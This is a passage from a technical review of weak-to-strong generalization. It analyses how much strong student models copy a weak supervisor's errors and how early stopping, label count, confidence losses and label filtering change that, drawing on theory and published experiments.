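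The two explanations predict different results on the student's training items. If larger students have trouble fitting the supervisor's errors, they should match fewer wrong weak labels even on training items. If their prior knowledge reduces copying only on new items, they might fit the wrong training labels as well as smaller students do and still repeat fewer errors on the test. Reporting agreement on both training and test items would help separate the two explanations, although prior knowledge could also slow the fitting of wrong labels during training.

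### When copying an error causes other mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes conditions under which a student can't fit its supervisor's mistakes without making others. A student is robust if it gives the same answer to neighbouring items, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a film review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A robust student that copies the error will also get the paraphrases wrong, so it will fit the supervisor's labels less well overall than one that corrects the error.

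For this to work, correctly labelled items must have enough mislabelled neighbours, a condition called expansion. A constant c measures its strength. In any large enough set of correctly labelled items that the student answers robustly and correctly, the neighbours must include at least c times as large a share of the mislabelled items. The supervisor must also be wrong on less than half the items in each class, and the student can't disagree with the weak labels too often. If the student is robust everywhere, the theorem gives

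student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class. The full bound adds a term for items where the student isn't robust. Lang and colleagues also extend the result to students that give most items the same answer as most of their neighbours, if expansion holds in a stronger form.

This bound rises with disagreement. For a robust student, it is below the supervisor's error rate only when disagreement is less than 1.5cα. If c is 1 and the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items, disagreement must be below 30%. A student that corrected every error would already disagree on 20%, which leaves less than 10 percentage points for any other disagreement. The theorem therefore supports following the supervisor closely, except where that would conflict with how the student treats similar items.

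Lang and colleagues tested the conditions on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that marked a review as positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numerical features. On the reviews that the rule labelled, the results were:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
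|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error rate | 4% | 35% |
| W, calculated from the other figures | about 14% | about 59% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors where expansion was strong. Where expansion was weaker, it repeated more than half of the rule's errors and was slightly less accurate than the rule. The values of W are rough because they come from rounded figures, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs. Some of the 59% may come from positive reviews that would be hard for any classifier.

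A student that only weighs individual words could fit the same rule perfectly using only "incredible" and "horrible", and its W would be 100%. Student size could matter if larger language models treat paraphrases more consistently, because they may then be less able to copy an error without also getting similar items wrong. The experiment didn't vary student size, so it doesn't test this.

### Misfit as a source of improvement

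In the theory of Charikar and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement always helps. They assume squared error, unlimited data and a student that picks the closest fit to the supervisor from a convex set containing the true function. The student's error is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit between the two. In the proof, the truth, the supervisor and the student are the corners of a triangle whose squared sides are the two errors and the misfit. Because the student is the closest point in the convex set to the supervisor, the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees, so the supervisor's error is at least the sum of the student's error and the misfit.

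The theorem doesn't cover classification, which includes nearly all the tasks in the original experiments. Charikar and colleagues explain that in their setting, the student can only move away from the supervisor in a direction that reduces its error, whereas a classifier can also disagree where the supervisor is right. They expect the relation to carry over to classification with additional terms, and they cite the earlier weak-to-strong experiments as evidence that the gain scales with disagreement. The NLP results fit this description better than the chess results, where larger students disagreed more with the smallest supervisors without becoming noticeably more accurate.

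A second theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited data and a student that can represent the truth exactly, but it adds error terms. Some of these shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. The added terms can be large in practice. In experiments on predicting molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues calculated the first theorem's limit on the student's error by subtracting misfit from the supervisor's error. On one dataset, with the largest supervisor, this limit averaged −0.89, even though a squared error can't be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39. Gain and misfit still rose together across these experiments.

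The theory doesn't predict that misfit will grow with student size. If a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, it can fit the supervisor at least as closely, so its misfit can only stay the same or shrink. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisor's error has components of 4 and 1. If both students can represent the truth exactly, a small student that can represent only the component of 1 has a misfit of 4 and an error of 1. A larger student that can represent both components has no misfit and copies the whole error of 5.

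More features alone therefore don't explain why agreement falls as students get larger. Larger pretrained models may also have features that suit the task better, or they may learn the task before they learn the supervisor's errors. The starting point could matter too. Li and Cai analyse linear students that start from zero, and they note that any other starting point requires separate treatment. A pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, and short finetuning may leave much of it in place.

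Charikar and colleagues also found that the larger network isn't always the stronger student. In a simulation, they pretrained two-layer supervisors and eight-layer students on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each, and misfit matched the student's gain. When they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, the smaller network learned better features, and misfit corresponded to the larger student's loss in accuracy. So even in a setting close to the theorem's, growing disagreement can mean the student is getting worse.

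### Whether a strong enough student would learn the errors

W could still eventually rise with student size, because naive finetuning rewards exact imitation. A student powerful enough to predict the supervisor on every item, with enough labels to learn how, should copy all the errors that follow a pattern. W would then be close to 100%, however well the student knew the task beforehand.

The size results are compatible with this argument because they come from limited data. A student may have the capacity to imitate its supervisor but not have seen enough labels to learn exactly where the supervisor goes wrong. Predicting another model's mistakes can be much harder than doing the task. W could then fall as students get better at the task, and rise again once they can also predict the supervisor well. The sizes in the experiments might all lie on the falling part of that curve. The experiment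 with the weak label in the prompt may represent the far end of the curve, since the student no longer had to predict the supervisor.

Regularization could also matter more for students that are good at imitation. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, reports that experiments have shown regularization to be critical in helping students surpass their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, dropout or low-rank updates, all of which restrict how a model can change in training. They suggest that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, so there was little imitation for these restrictions to prevent.

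A direct test would vary student size and the number of weak labels together. If large students don't learn the supervisor's errors because they have too little data, their W should rise with the number of labels, while the W of students trained on ground truth for the same items should stay level or fall. With enough labels, the largest students might then repeat more of the supervisor's errors than the small ones.

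## How agreement changes as training goes on

A student that would copy its supervisor completely, given enough weak labels and training, can be more accurate earlier in training. W, the student's agreement with its supervisor on items the supervisor gets wrong, therefore depends partly on when training stops.

A student can overfit to weak labels without seeing any item twice, whereas models usually overfit by memorising the labels of items they see repeatedly. The supervisor's errors follow a pattern, so each new batch contains more examples of it, and the student applies what it learns from them to the test items.

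Wrong labels also have more influence on training once the student has mostly learned the task. With cross-entropy, each item pushes the student's answer in proportion to the difference between the label and the student's probability. Take 1,000 yes-or-no items with hard labels, 300 of them wrong. A student that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5 from every item, or 350 in total from the right labels and 150 from the wrong ones. Once it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every item, the push is 0.1 from each right label and 0.9 from each wrong one. The totals are then 70 and 270, so most of the push is toward the supervisor's errors.

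If 30% of the supervisor's labels are wrong at random, training settles where the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, so its most likely answer stays correct. If the wrong labels share some feature, the student can learn to copy the supervisor's errors on items with that feature while still answering the other items correctly. With unlimited labels from the supervisor, a student able to represent the supervisor could keep doing this until it imitated the supervisor completely.

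During the first pass over the data, every batch is new to the student, so its loss on each batch measures how well it predicts the supervisor on unseen items. The student can keep getting better at this while its accuracy against the ground truth gets worse.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

The clearest evidence that a student's accuracy can fall during training comes from reward modelling, because Burns and colleagues trained those students for a single pass. No student saw the same comparison twice, though one dialogue can appear in several comparisons. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the pass was over.

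The team compared each student at the end of training with the same student when its ground-truth accuracy was highest. Stopping at that point added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on the NLP tasks, where students trained for up to two passes.

Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to use the true labels to decide when to stop training. Without true labels, a researcher can stop when the student best matches the weak labels on a validation set. On the NLP tasks, stopping on true labels gave a PGR (performance gap recovered) about 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels, and about 15 points higher when the gap between student and supervisor was large. Stopping on weak labels does little to prevent copied errors, because copying an error makes the student match those labels better.

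The gains from perfect stopping are probably a little too high because, as Burns and colleagues note, noisy evaluations may inflate the best accuracies. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of half a percentage point. The best of the ten will look about 0.8 points better than it is, on average. If the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, that adds 8 points of PGR, more than the whole gain in reward modelling. The real effect should be smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints share most of their errors. Noise also wouldn't explain why accuracy fell mainly when the gap was large.

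### From accuracy and agreement to W

A fall in accuracy doesn't establish that W rose, because the student could be losing items that the supervisor gets right. Burns and colleagues also plotted overall agreement during training for three datasets, but not W. On a two-answer task, the supervisor's accuracy p is the same at every checkpoint, so the earlier formulas give

change in W = (change in A − change in s) / (2(1 − p))

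change in R = (change in A + change in s) / (2p)

W therefore rises between two checkpoints exactly when agreement increases by more than accuracy does. If accuracy falls while agreement holds steady or rises, W must have gone up. These invented checkpoints end at the student from the worked example, whose supervisor is 70% accurate:

| Checkpoint | R | W | Agreement (A) | Accuracy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
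| Early | 0.80 | 0.50 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.45 | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| End | 0.90 | 0.60 | 81.0% | 75.0% |

Agreement rises by about 5 points in each interval, but for different reasons. In the first interval, the student learns the task, so it matches more of the supervisor's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. In the second interval, R stays the same and the student matches 45 more of the supervisor's errors per 1,000 items. Early stopping based on weak labels would select the last checkpoint, where agreement is highest, although the middle one is more accurate.

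Accuracy could also have ended at 75% without any new copying, if W had stayed at 0.45 and R had fallen to about 0.84. Agreement would then have dropped to 72%, so looking at agreement as well as accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

The published gains from early stopping suggest smaller changes than the one in the table. In the worked example, the supervisor and the ceiling are 14.5 points apart, so losing 15 points of PGR lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. If R didn't change, W would have risen by about 7 points. Losing 5 points of PGR, as in reward modelling, would mean that W rose by 2 to 3 points. In either case, W would have risen more if R also rose, and less if R fell.

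A late rise in W is harder to explain by shared difficulty than a high final W. The test items haven't changed, and the student answered some of them correctly a few hundred steps earlier, so those items weren't beyond its ability. The student may have forgotten part of the task instead of copying, but then R should fall too.

### Different errors, different curves

The agreement curves come from the experiment with several sets of equally accurate labels, most with planted errors. When the labels came from a real weak supervisor, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn its errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students overfit much faster. When the errors were random, generalization often kept improving until the end of training.

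These accounts of what students learned are interpretations, because the curves show overall agreement, which combines R and W. If the supervisor's errors are random, R = s and W = 1 − s, where s is the student's accuracy. With labels that are 70% accurate, agreement then rises from 50% to 70% as the student's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. In this case, any increase in agreement comes from learning the task, and W falls as agreement rises.

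With a real supervisor, rising agreement could also come from copied errors. To show that W rose in the second phase, a researcher would need to look at both agreement and accuracy at the same training steps.

A small model's errors follow a more complicated pattern than prompt length, so the student probably has time to learn the task before it starts copying them. Future models may start copying human errors sooner if they can already predict those errors well.

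### Whether the NLP students stopped early

The stopping rule also affects how to interpret the finding that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors. The main text of the paper by Burns and colleagues rules out early stopping, but an appendix describes it for the NLP runs, based on accuracy against the weak labels on a validation set. The chess and reward modelling runs did not stop early.

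If the appendix is right about the runs in the agreement graphs, W could be biased in either direction. Agreement at the chosen checkpoint is equal to or higher than at the end of training, at least on the validation set. Accuracy was also higher there, judging by the roughly 5 points of PGR that the rule gained, so by the formulas above R must be higher too. W is lower if stopping early raised accuracy more than agreement, and higher if it raised agreement more.

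The early-stopping rule could distort the trend only if it affected large students differently from small ones. This is plausible, because overfitting was worst when the gap between student and supervisor was large. Stopping early may have prevented more copied errors in the largest students than in smaller ones, which would lower the largest students' W and exaggerate the trend. But the rule can't explain the whole trend, because larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors in reward modelling, where training ran to the end of the pass. Reporting the NLP students at both checkpoints would show how much of the trend depends on the rule.

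### Stopping time in theory

*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that a student can learn the task before it learns the errors. The proof uses artificial images made of three patches, two with information about the class and one with noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the "hard" kind of information, so it mislabels half of the images that have only that kind. The student is a nonlinear network that can represent the task perfectly. With enough weak labels, there is very likely an early point in training when the student labels every training image correctly, including those the supervisor mislabelled. At that point it also gets nearly all new images right, so W is close to zero.

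In a run with 20,000 weak labels, test accuracy nearly reached 100% and then fell as the student went on to fit the wrong labels. The paper observes this second phase but doesn't prove it. It suggests that wrong labels come to dominate training, as in the calculation with 1,000 items, and that the student then forgets the hard information.

Forgetting and copying would have different effects on W. In this run, 30% of the images had only hard information, and the supervisor was 85% accurate. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would also be 85% accurate, with a W of 100%. A student that forgot the hard information and guessed on those images independently of the supervisor would have the same accuracy but a W of 50%. The paper plots the student's accuracy on the training labels and on the test, but we can't tell from these plots which happened.

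Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the effect of stopping time for a simpler student. Both models are networks with a fixed random first layer, and only the output weights change in training. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, while the student has infinitely many and trains on unlimited weak labels with squared loss. The student learns each component of the supervisor's predictions at a separate rate. After time t, it has learned a share

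1 − e^(−ψt)

of a component, where ψ measures how strongly the student's features express it. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a component with ψ = 1 but only 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. Stopping early helps when the truth is mostly in the fast components and the supervisor's errors are mostly in the slow ones.

If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor. At the best stopping time, the student's error can be as low as roughly the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of about 0.01. This improvement can fail when the truth has both fast and slow components, because they need different stopping times. For the type of network studied most closely, the results also depend on an unproved assumption that its features behave like Gaussian features, though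 simulations matched the formulas closely.

A student that stops training early has learned only part of the supervisor's prediction, which can cancel some of the supervisor's error. If the true value is 2 and the supervisor predicts 2.5, a student that has learned 80% of that prediction will output 2. Li and Cai's general formula for linear students includes a term for this effect. The formula requires a stopping time that doesn't depend on the labels, so it doesn't cover students that stop when they best match the weak labels.

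### The number of weak labels

Training on too few labels can have a similar effect to stopping early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor and student are linear models with the same features, and both train to convergence without regularization. The supervisor's labels are an exact linear function of those features. With fewer labels than features, the student can't recover the whole function, and the part it misses may be mostly wrong or mostly right. Once it has as many labels as features, it generally copies the supervisor exactly.

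The student therefore beats its supervisor only for certain numbers of labels, which depend on the noise and on how the inputs vary. The paper also analyses students with more random features than their supervisor, for which more weak labels eventually hurt if the number of labels limits the student, but help if the number of features does.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* reports a different effect of the amount of data. With 75 weak labels, its student fitted the training labels perfectly and was about as accurate as the supervisor. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the supervisor, even though the theory predicts that it fits the wrong labels too. With 20,000, it did best early in training and then got worse, so early stopping mattered most when weak labels were plentiful.

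The same paper tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed and noise added around the edges. Over five runs of fixed length, the average difference between student and supervisor was:

| Weak labels | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's gain (points of accuracy) | −1.4 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts, but the students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points between runs, so the decline after 1,000 labels could be noise.

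Regularization is a third way to limit the student. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that in ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, a student can make up for too little regularization in its supervisor. This result may not hold for finetuned language models, since stronger regularization didn't help in the original experiments.

Evidence from language models is less direct. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study of models that learn from other models' predictions, for the finding that a student's advantage over its teacher shrinks toward zero as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows.

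The study also compares hard and soft labels. It increased the training data for students with 198 million parameters from about 4 billion tokens (units of text) to at least 128 billion. With more data, students that learned the teacher's full probabilities became better calibrated to both the teacher and real text, while those that learned only the teacher's top choice became better calibrated to that choice but worse calibrated to real text. Long training might therefore be riskier with hard labels, as in the chess experiments. But these students were predicting the next token, and calibration doesn't determine which answers they share with the teacher.

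Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong language models also overfit to wrong weak labels in mathematics. Removing the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, and students then generalize badly to hard ones. They raised PGR, to as much as 100% for some models, by improving both the labels and the questions. Burns and colleagues also had limited success with filtering. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of items on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

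### Measuring W during training

To find out whether a student learns the supervisor's errors late in training, a researcher should report W and R at several checkpoints, with the same figures for the ground-truth-trained student after the same number of steps. If the ground-truth-trained student's W is 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40 at the three checkpoints in the table, excess agreement is 0, 0.03 and 0.20, so most of it appears in the second half of training, when accuracy falls.

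Matching the training steps matters because the ground-truth-trained student's W also changes as it learns. If the researcher compared the early checkpoint with the fully trained reference, excess agreement would appear to be 0.10, even though the two students had the same W at that stage.

If the report includes a "best" checkpoint, the researcher should choose it using different items from those used to calculate W. On a yes-or-no task, choosing the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy favours one that happened to do well on the supervisor-wrong items, which makes W look too low.

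During the first pass, the researcher can measure W with little extra work by recording the student's answers to each batch before training on it. The student hasn't seen those items yet, and they usually far outnumber the test items. From the second pass on, the researcher has to measure W on separate test items.

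## How an auxiliary confidence loss lowers agreement with errors

Naive finetuning trains the student to match the weak label on every item, even when the student's own answer is better. Burns and colleagues reduced this effect by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which also trains the student on its own current answers. On the NLP tasks, this loss lowered agreement with the supervisor, mostly on the items the supervisor gets wrong, and made the largest students much more accurate.

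### Mixing the weak label with the student's answer

For a yes-or-no item, let q be the weak label and f the student's probability of "yes". The student's hardened answer h is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies (CE):

L = (1 − α) CE(f, q) + α CE(f, h)

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α)q + αh)

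The student therefore trains with ordinary cross-entropy on a label that mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction. Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label is 0.2, so the supervisor's answer is "no", while the student leans toward "yes" with a probability of 0.7. The push on the student is the target minus its current probability:

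| | Target | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning (α = 0) | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Naive finetuning changes the student's answer to "no". With α at 0.5, the student's probability for "yes" falls only to 0.6, so its answer stays "yes". With α at 0.75, the student becomes more confident in "yes".

When h is 1, the target is at least α, whatever the weak label. So once α reaches 0.5, the target can't fall on the supervisor's side if the student disagrees with the supervisor. (At exactly 0.5, a hard label of 0 gives a tie.) Training on other items can still change the student's answer, but this item no longer pushes the student to switch to the supervisor's answer.

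The same rule strengthens errors that the student has already copied. If the student also leans toward "no" in the example, the target falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.05.

The warm-up matters because it gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels. α starts at 0 and rises linearly to its maximum over the first 20% of training. If the weak label is 0.2 and the student disagrees with it, the target crosses 0.5 toward the student's answer when α reaches 0.375. That happens 15% of the way through training if the maximum is 0.5, and 10% if it is 0.75. Before then, the weak labels can still change the student's answers. If α were 0.5 from the start, training would reinforce the student's initial answers before it had learned the task.

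The warm-up may also explain why the loss had so little effect when the prompt contained the weak label. During the warm-up, a student could learn to repeat the label, and its own answers would then be copies of the supervisor's.

### The threshold and class balance

Burns and colleagues set the threshold for each batch of 32 items so that exactly half of the student's probabilities are above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. If every probability in a batch is between 0.6 and 0.9, the lower half still count as "no".

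Without some rule like this, a student could make the second term small by giving the same confident answer to everything. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that reward any probability far from 0.5, but these worked poorly when one class was much more common than the other or when they left out the rebalancing.

The rule introduces errors of its own. A random batch of 32 items from a balanced dataset seldom contains exactly 16 "yes" items; the number is off by 2.2 on average. Even a student that ranks every item correctly would therefore get the wrong hardened answer on about 7% of items.

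Unlike naive finetuning, the rule also gives the student the information that half of the answers should be "yes". Suppose a supervisor answers "yes" on 600 of 1,000 balanced test items. At least 100 of those answers are wrong, and a student that has learned to expect an even split may avoid some of these errors without knowing more about the task. Burns and colleagues found that balancing had little or no effect in most cases but significantly improved results in a few settings.

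A researcher can check how much of a fall in W comes from class balance by giving the naive student the same information. The researcher counts as "yes" the half of the test items to which the student gives the highest probability of "yes", then recalculates W. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the split from the supervisor's predictions, but if the supervisor answers "yes" too often, the estimated share of "yes" items would also be too high.

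### Results in the original experiments

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, students recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with naive finetuning, and on some datasets where supervisor and student were close in size, the loss helped little or hurt performance.

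The team tuned its methods on smaller models and eight datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the datasets. The large gain is therefore unlikely to come from tuning the methods to the evaluation. Comparisons between student sizes are less reliable, because the largest students also had a higher α. If W falls faster with size under the confidence loss than under naive finetuning, the higher α could explain part of the difference.

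In a handful of settings, overall agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which puts W below one half.

The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with about 15 for naive students. Students trained with the loss had therefore lost less accuracy by the time they stopped.

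The confidence loss seems to raise the student's best accuracy as well as prevent a later decline from overfitting. Even if perfect early stopping added 15 points for the smallest supervisor and largest student, naive finetuning would reach a PGR of only about 40%, far below the 80% reached with the loss.

### The loss also protects the student's own mistakes

The loss treats a student's new mistakes the same way as its corrections. Suppose the weak label is 0.8, the right answer is "yes", and the student leans toward "no". The target is 0.8 under naive finetuning, but 0.4 with α at 0.5 and 0.2 with α at 0.75. Both of these lower targets are below 0.5, so the correct label can no longer pull the student back to "yes".

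Favoring the student's answer whenever the two models disagree helps only if the student is right in more than half of those cases, which, by the earlier formula for s − p, happens exactly when the student is already more accurate than the supervisor. A student that is only slightly more accurate than the supervisor when the warm-up ends, or no more accurate, has little to gain. This would fit the slightly worse results for small students.

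A lower W can therefore come from more disagreement of every kind. In the table below, the naive and ground-truth-trained students are those from the worked example with a 70% accurate supervisor. The other two rows are invented outcomes of adding the confidence loss:

| | R | W | Excess agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75.0% | 34% |
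| Confidence loss, good outcome | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 81.6% | 80% |
| Confidence loss, bad outcome | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 72.5% | 17% |
| Trained on ground truth | 0.95 | 0.40 | – | 84.5% | 100% |

W falls by 15 points and excess agreement is the same in both outcomes; only R differs. Per 1,000 items, the student in the bad outcome correctly answers 45 more of the items the supervisor gets wrong, but makes 70 more errors on the items the supervisor gets right.

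Burns and colleagues plotted agreement separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. Agreement fell mainly on the items it got wrong, which suggests that the loss mostly reduced copied errors. But they didn't include a curve for students trained on ground truth, so the graph doesn't show how much excess agreement remained.

The best reference here would be a student trained on the ground truth with the same confidence loss. The usual reference student has neither the loss nor the information about class balance, so subtracting its W mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the loss. Training four students, two on weak labels and two on true labels, with and without the loss in each case, would separate the two effects.

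Goel and colleagues trained all their students with a version of the auxiliary confidence loss, so the 28% rate of repeated errors in their experiments can't show how much the loss reduces copying.

### Tests with open models

The research group EleutherAI tested the loss with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. It set α to 0.5 and used the median of the latest 32 predictions as the threshold. It excluded four datasets on which all the models were nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21.

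This is weak evidence for a typical benefit. A paired t-test gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079 (both one-sided). A test that counted only wins would give p of about 0.013 for 16 wins on 21 datasets. The signed-rank p-value is higher, so the losses on the other five datasets were probably larger than the typical gain.

The test is consistent with the original results. EleutherAI estimated where its models would lie on the original graphs, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, and the loss made little difference in that part of the graphs too.

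EleutherAI measured PGR, not W, and calculated it from AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. It doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes", so it wouldn't reflect any benefit that came only from correcting that threshold.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a larger student, Qwen-14B, and two supervisors. The selective method in the table is their own. Test accuracies were:

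| Dataset and supervisor | Supervisor | Naive student | Confidence loss | Selective method | Trained on ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
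| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six comparisons and made almost no difference in a fifth. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The naive student was only one point ahead of that supervisor, which fits the argument that the loss needs a student with a lead. But on BoolQ with the stronger supervisor, the naive student led by only two points and the loss still helped, so the size of the lead is at best a rough predictor of whether the loss will help.

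These accuracies only put an upper limit on W. On SciQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, W is at most 63% for the naive student, 50% with the confidence loss and 47% with the selective method. On BoolQ with the same supervisor, accuracy fell, and W could have fallen too, as in the bad outcome above.

### Other ways to weaken the pull of wrong labels

The selective method uses the weak label for only some items. Lang, Huang and Li train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer an item correctly, using other datasets where they can check its answers against the ground truth. If this probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar items. In terms of the mixed target, α is 1 where the student's answer is used and roughly 0 elsewhere, whereas the confidence loss uses the same α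 for all items. The selective method had the highest accuracy of any weakly supervised student in all six comparisons.

Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss, whose target is the product of the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer, rescaled to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.2, the target is 0.37 if the student's probability is 0.7, and 0.69 if it is 0.9. The target therefore falls on the same side of 0.5 as the more confident model's probability. In early tests, this loss did better than naive finetuning on two NLP tasks but worse than the main confidence loss. In the experiments with Qwen-14B, results with the two losses never differed by more than about 1.6 points.

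*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no item, the reverse cross-entropy is

−[f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)]

and its push on the student is f(1 − f) log(q/(1 − q)). With a weak label of 0.2, an undecided student at 0.5 gets a push of −0.35, about the same as the −0.30 from ordinary cross-entropy. A student at 0.95 gets a push of only −0.07, compared with −0.75. A student that already disagrees confidently can therefore keep its answer, right or wrong. In the paper's experiments, students trained this way consistently did better than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

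The same paper found that the confidence loss improved results slightly with α set to 0.2, a low value chosen because small batches made the loss unstable. At that setting, the target still favors the supervisor's answer for any weak label below 0.375, so the student has little protection from the supervisor's more confident errors.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* combines ordinary and reverse cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence. It defines confidence as 1 − H/log K, where H is the entropy of the weak label and K is the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no label of 0.8 therefore has a confidence of 0.28, and a label of 0.95 has 0.71.

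An adaptive version of the confidence loss, first developed for vision models, changes α during training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes both this version and the original among its baselines. The adaptive version did worse than naive finetuning in four of the six comparisons by Lang, Huang and Li.

### Removing labels that are probably wrong

Filtering the supervisor's labels leaves fewer errors for the student to copy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, 98% of the kept labels were correct, and in five of eight settings the students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on the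 ground truth. In one other setting they were significantly better.

Filtering also changes which items the student trains on, so the usual ground-truth-trained student is no longer a clean reference. In chess, the filter favoured easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a better reference student for this task, on the same filtered puzzles but with the official answers. With a supervisor of 0.6 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the results were:

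| Training puzzles | Labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Supervisor's moves | 38.1% |
| Filtered | Supervisor's moves | 44.1% |
| Filtered | Official answers | 43.6% |
| Random | Official answers | 39.9% |

Most of the gain came from the choice of puzzles, since the labels in the two filtered sets differ on fewer than 5% of items. Excess agreement between the two students trained on filtered puzzles would isolate the effect of the remaining wrong labels.

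Students trained on the supervisor's moves were also slightly more accurate at all four sizes tested. Stockfish, a chess engine, often rated the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves above the official ones. A student that repeats such a move raises W even though it has learned a good move.

*DC-W2S* (2026) also selects a subset of noisy weak labels, to train models that score the individual steps of biological reasoning. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal features, but its students did worse than with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Those classifiers had learned from the same weak labels, whereas the trust functions and the selective method learned from true labels on other data.

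Some true labels may be necessary. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' predictions and students' predictions, where only the truth differs. In one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's, and in the other its error is 1 higher. No method that uses only predictions can tell these situations apart, however much unlabelled data it has. The confidence loss has the same limitation, because neither the weak labels nor the student's answers show which model is right when the two disagree.

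The main results for the selective method and the trust functions give accuracy and the share of a gap recovered, but not W or R.
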